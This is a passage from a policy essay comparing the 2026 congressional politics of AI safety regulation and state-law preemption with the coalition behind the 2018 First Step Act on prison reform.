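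Most people on the left already accept that the government may regulate companies. Their problem is trusting AI safety advocates, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people who build AI. Critics had the same suspicion of the Kochs. Public First made it harder to earn the left's trust when one of its committees spent more than $1.6 million in North Carolina to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, survive a challenge from a progressive. The choice was understandable because Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, but progressives could reasonably see it as tech money defeating one of their own.

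Sanders and the AFL-CIO can reassure the left in a way that Amodei cannot. Shuler said she would "applaud any serious effort" to regulate dangerous AI, but she rejected preemption in the same statement. So the people who could best vouch for a safety bill on the left also have firm views about what they would concede to pass it. By contrast, Colson and Nolan could bring conservatives to prison reform without asking for anything that progressives hated.

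Leicht proposes having safety organizations in every political camp, each able to argue in that camp's terms. This seems sensible, and resembles what foundations did when they paid conservatives to make a conservative case for prison reform. He also warns that such groups need time to build a reputation. The conservative campaign on prisons took more than thirty years to go from Colson's ministry to the First Step Act.

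### Who controls the agenda

Nobody in the 2026 AI negotiations had the leverage Grassley had in 2018. Obernolte had some standing as chair of the House Republican Policy Committee, but he was offering the administration something it wanted rather than withholding something it needed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

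Democrats take control of the agenda in January, but they disagree about how to use it. As of October, Jeffries had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, challenged Schumer for the leadership. Schumer won on 1 December without having said whether he supported such a committee.

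A Democratic leader can bring a bill to the Senate floor, but with 56 Democrats voting yes, it would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The First Step Act also needed 11 Senate Republicans in 2018, but Trump urged them to vote for it, and he could urge them to vote against an AI bill. This is the strongest practical reason for Trahan to keep Obernolte on the bill, since he and its other Republican sponsors might show Trump that signing it would not divide his party.

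Trump might accept some AI rules. He reversed himself on sentencing within months, and his March 2026 framework asked Congress for a national AI standard, though a "minimally burdensome" one. But there is no sign yet that anyone in the White House wants AI safety rules as much as Kushner wanted prison reform.

Delay also affects AI policy differently than it affected prison reform. When McConnell refused to schedule the SRCA, nothing changed for federal prisoners, because no state could shorten their sentences. When Congress does nothing on AI, the states keep legislating, and Democrats will soon hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments. Supporters of regulation could therefore block preemption in 2025 and still pursue regulation in the states. The industry can just as easily block federal safety rules, and any bill that combines preemption with safety rules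 gives each side a reason to stop it.

Restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China may pass sooner. Members of both parties want to add them to Congress's annual defence bill, and both Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson have said they support this. As with the First Step Act, the bill that carries them need not have much to do with the subject. But safety advocates and unions don't have to agree about state law to support chip controls, and Republicans can support them as a way of competing with China.

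### Different fears and one bill

Leicht doubts that parents worried about chatbots, unions worried about layoffs and scientists worried about extinction can agree on much more than a statement against the AI industry. He points out that a ten-year moratorium was easy to oppose because it blocked "everyone's favorite idea". Once Congress considers a particular law, each group would prefer one that directly addresses its own concern. Benjamin Levin had the same worry about prison reformers.

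The First Step Act supports the usual reply that partners who can agree on a bill don't need to share reasons for it. But its supporters could agree because the bill gave each of them something and took little away. Most of what was new in the June draft went to safety advocates, while some of the concessions would have come from unions and child safety groups.

How much they would have lost is less clear than their statements suggest. The freeze covered the development of AI models, while unions and parents care mostly about how people use them, which states could still have regulated. The 203 state lawmakers reasonably objected that tech companies would use the provision in court to attack other state laws. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the safety valve gives this fear some basis. Clearer drafting could remove some of the danger, and the July bill protected rules for children, for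 businesses that use AI and for government purchasing.

Floor preemption might let the partners agree, because unions would keep strong state laws and safety advocates would still get federal audits. If the partners reject it anyway, the worry about slogans will look much stronger. The bill would also have to win over Republicans who want a single national standard, and they would get less from it than from the June draft.

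### Where the comparison fails

Reformers could show sceptical conservatives that Texas had cut its prison growth without causing a crime wave, but no state can offer similar evidence that its law prevents an AI catastrophe. California can count the safety plans that companies publish, but if no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the law prevented one. The existing frontier AI laws come from three states run by Democrats, and the White House helped stop the Republican bill in Utah.

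Sentencing reform also had identifiable beneficiaries, such as Alice Johnson, while the people a frontier safety law protects don't know they are its beneficiaries. This may be why ARI's campaign against preemption, as Leicht describes it, used images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Those children were victims of a different problem from the one that frontier audits address.

Money also matters more in AI politics than it did in prison reform. Cotton had some sheriffs and prosecutors behind him in 2018, but no rich industry stood to lose from shorter federal sentences. Reform was easier to support because hardly anyone would spend millions to punish a politician for it. AI companies and their investors have a great deal at stake, and they can spend millions on a single primary. Unusually, advocates of regulation also have money from the AI industry, which has stopped Leading the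 Future from dominating but has turned some races into contests between two groups of donors. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking positions on AI at all.

The hardest difference to allow for is that AI changes faster than sentencing law. Congress could reuse much of the 2015 sentencing bill in 2018 because mandatory minimums had not changed in the meantime. Trahan has had to revise her bill twice in six months, and the latest outline adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which is also an argument against waiting three years for a better federal bill. In 2018 people could at least estimate how much delay harmed prisoners. Delaying an AI law might do no harm, if no dangerous system appears before a stronger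 law does, or it might do far more harm than Congress has ever risked by waiting.
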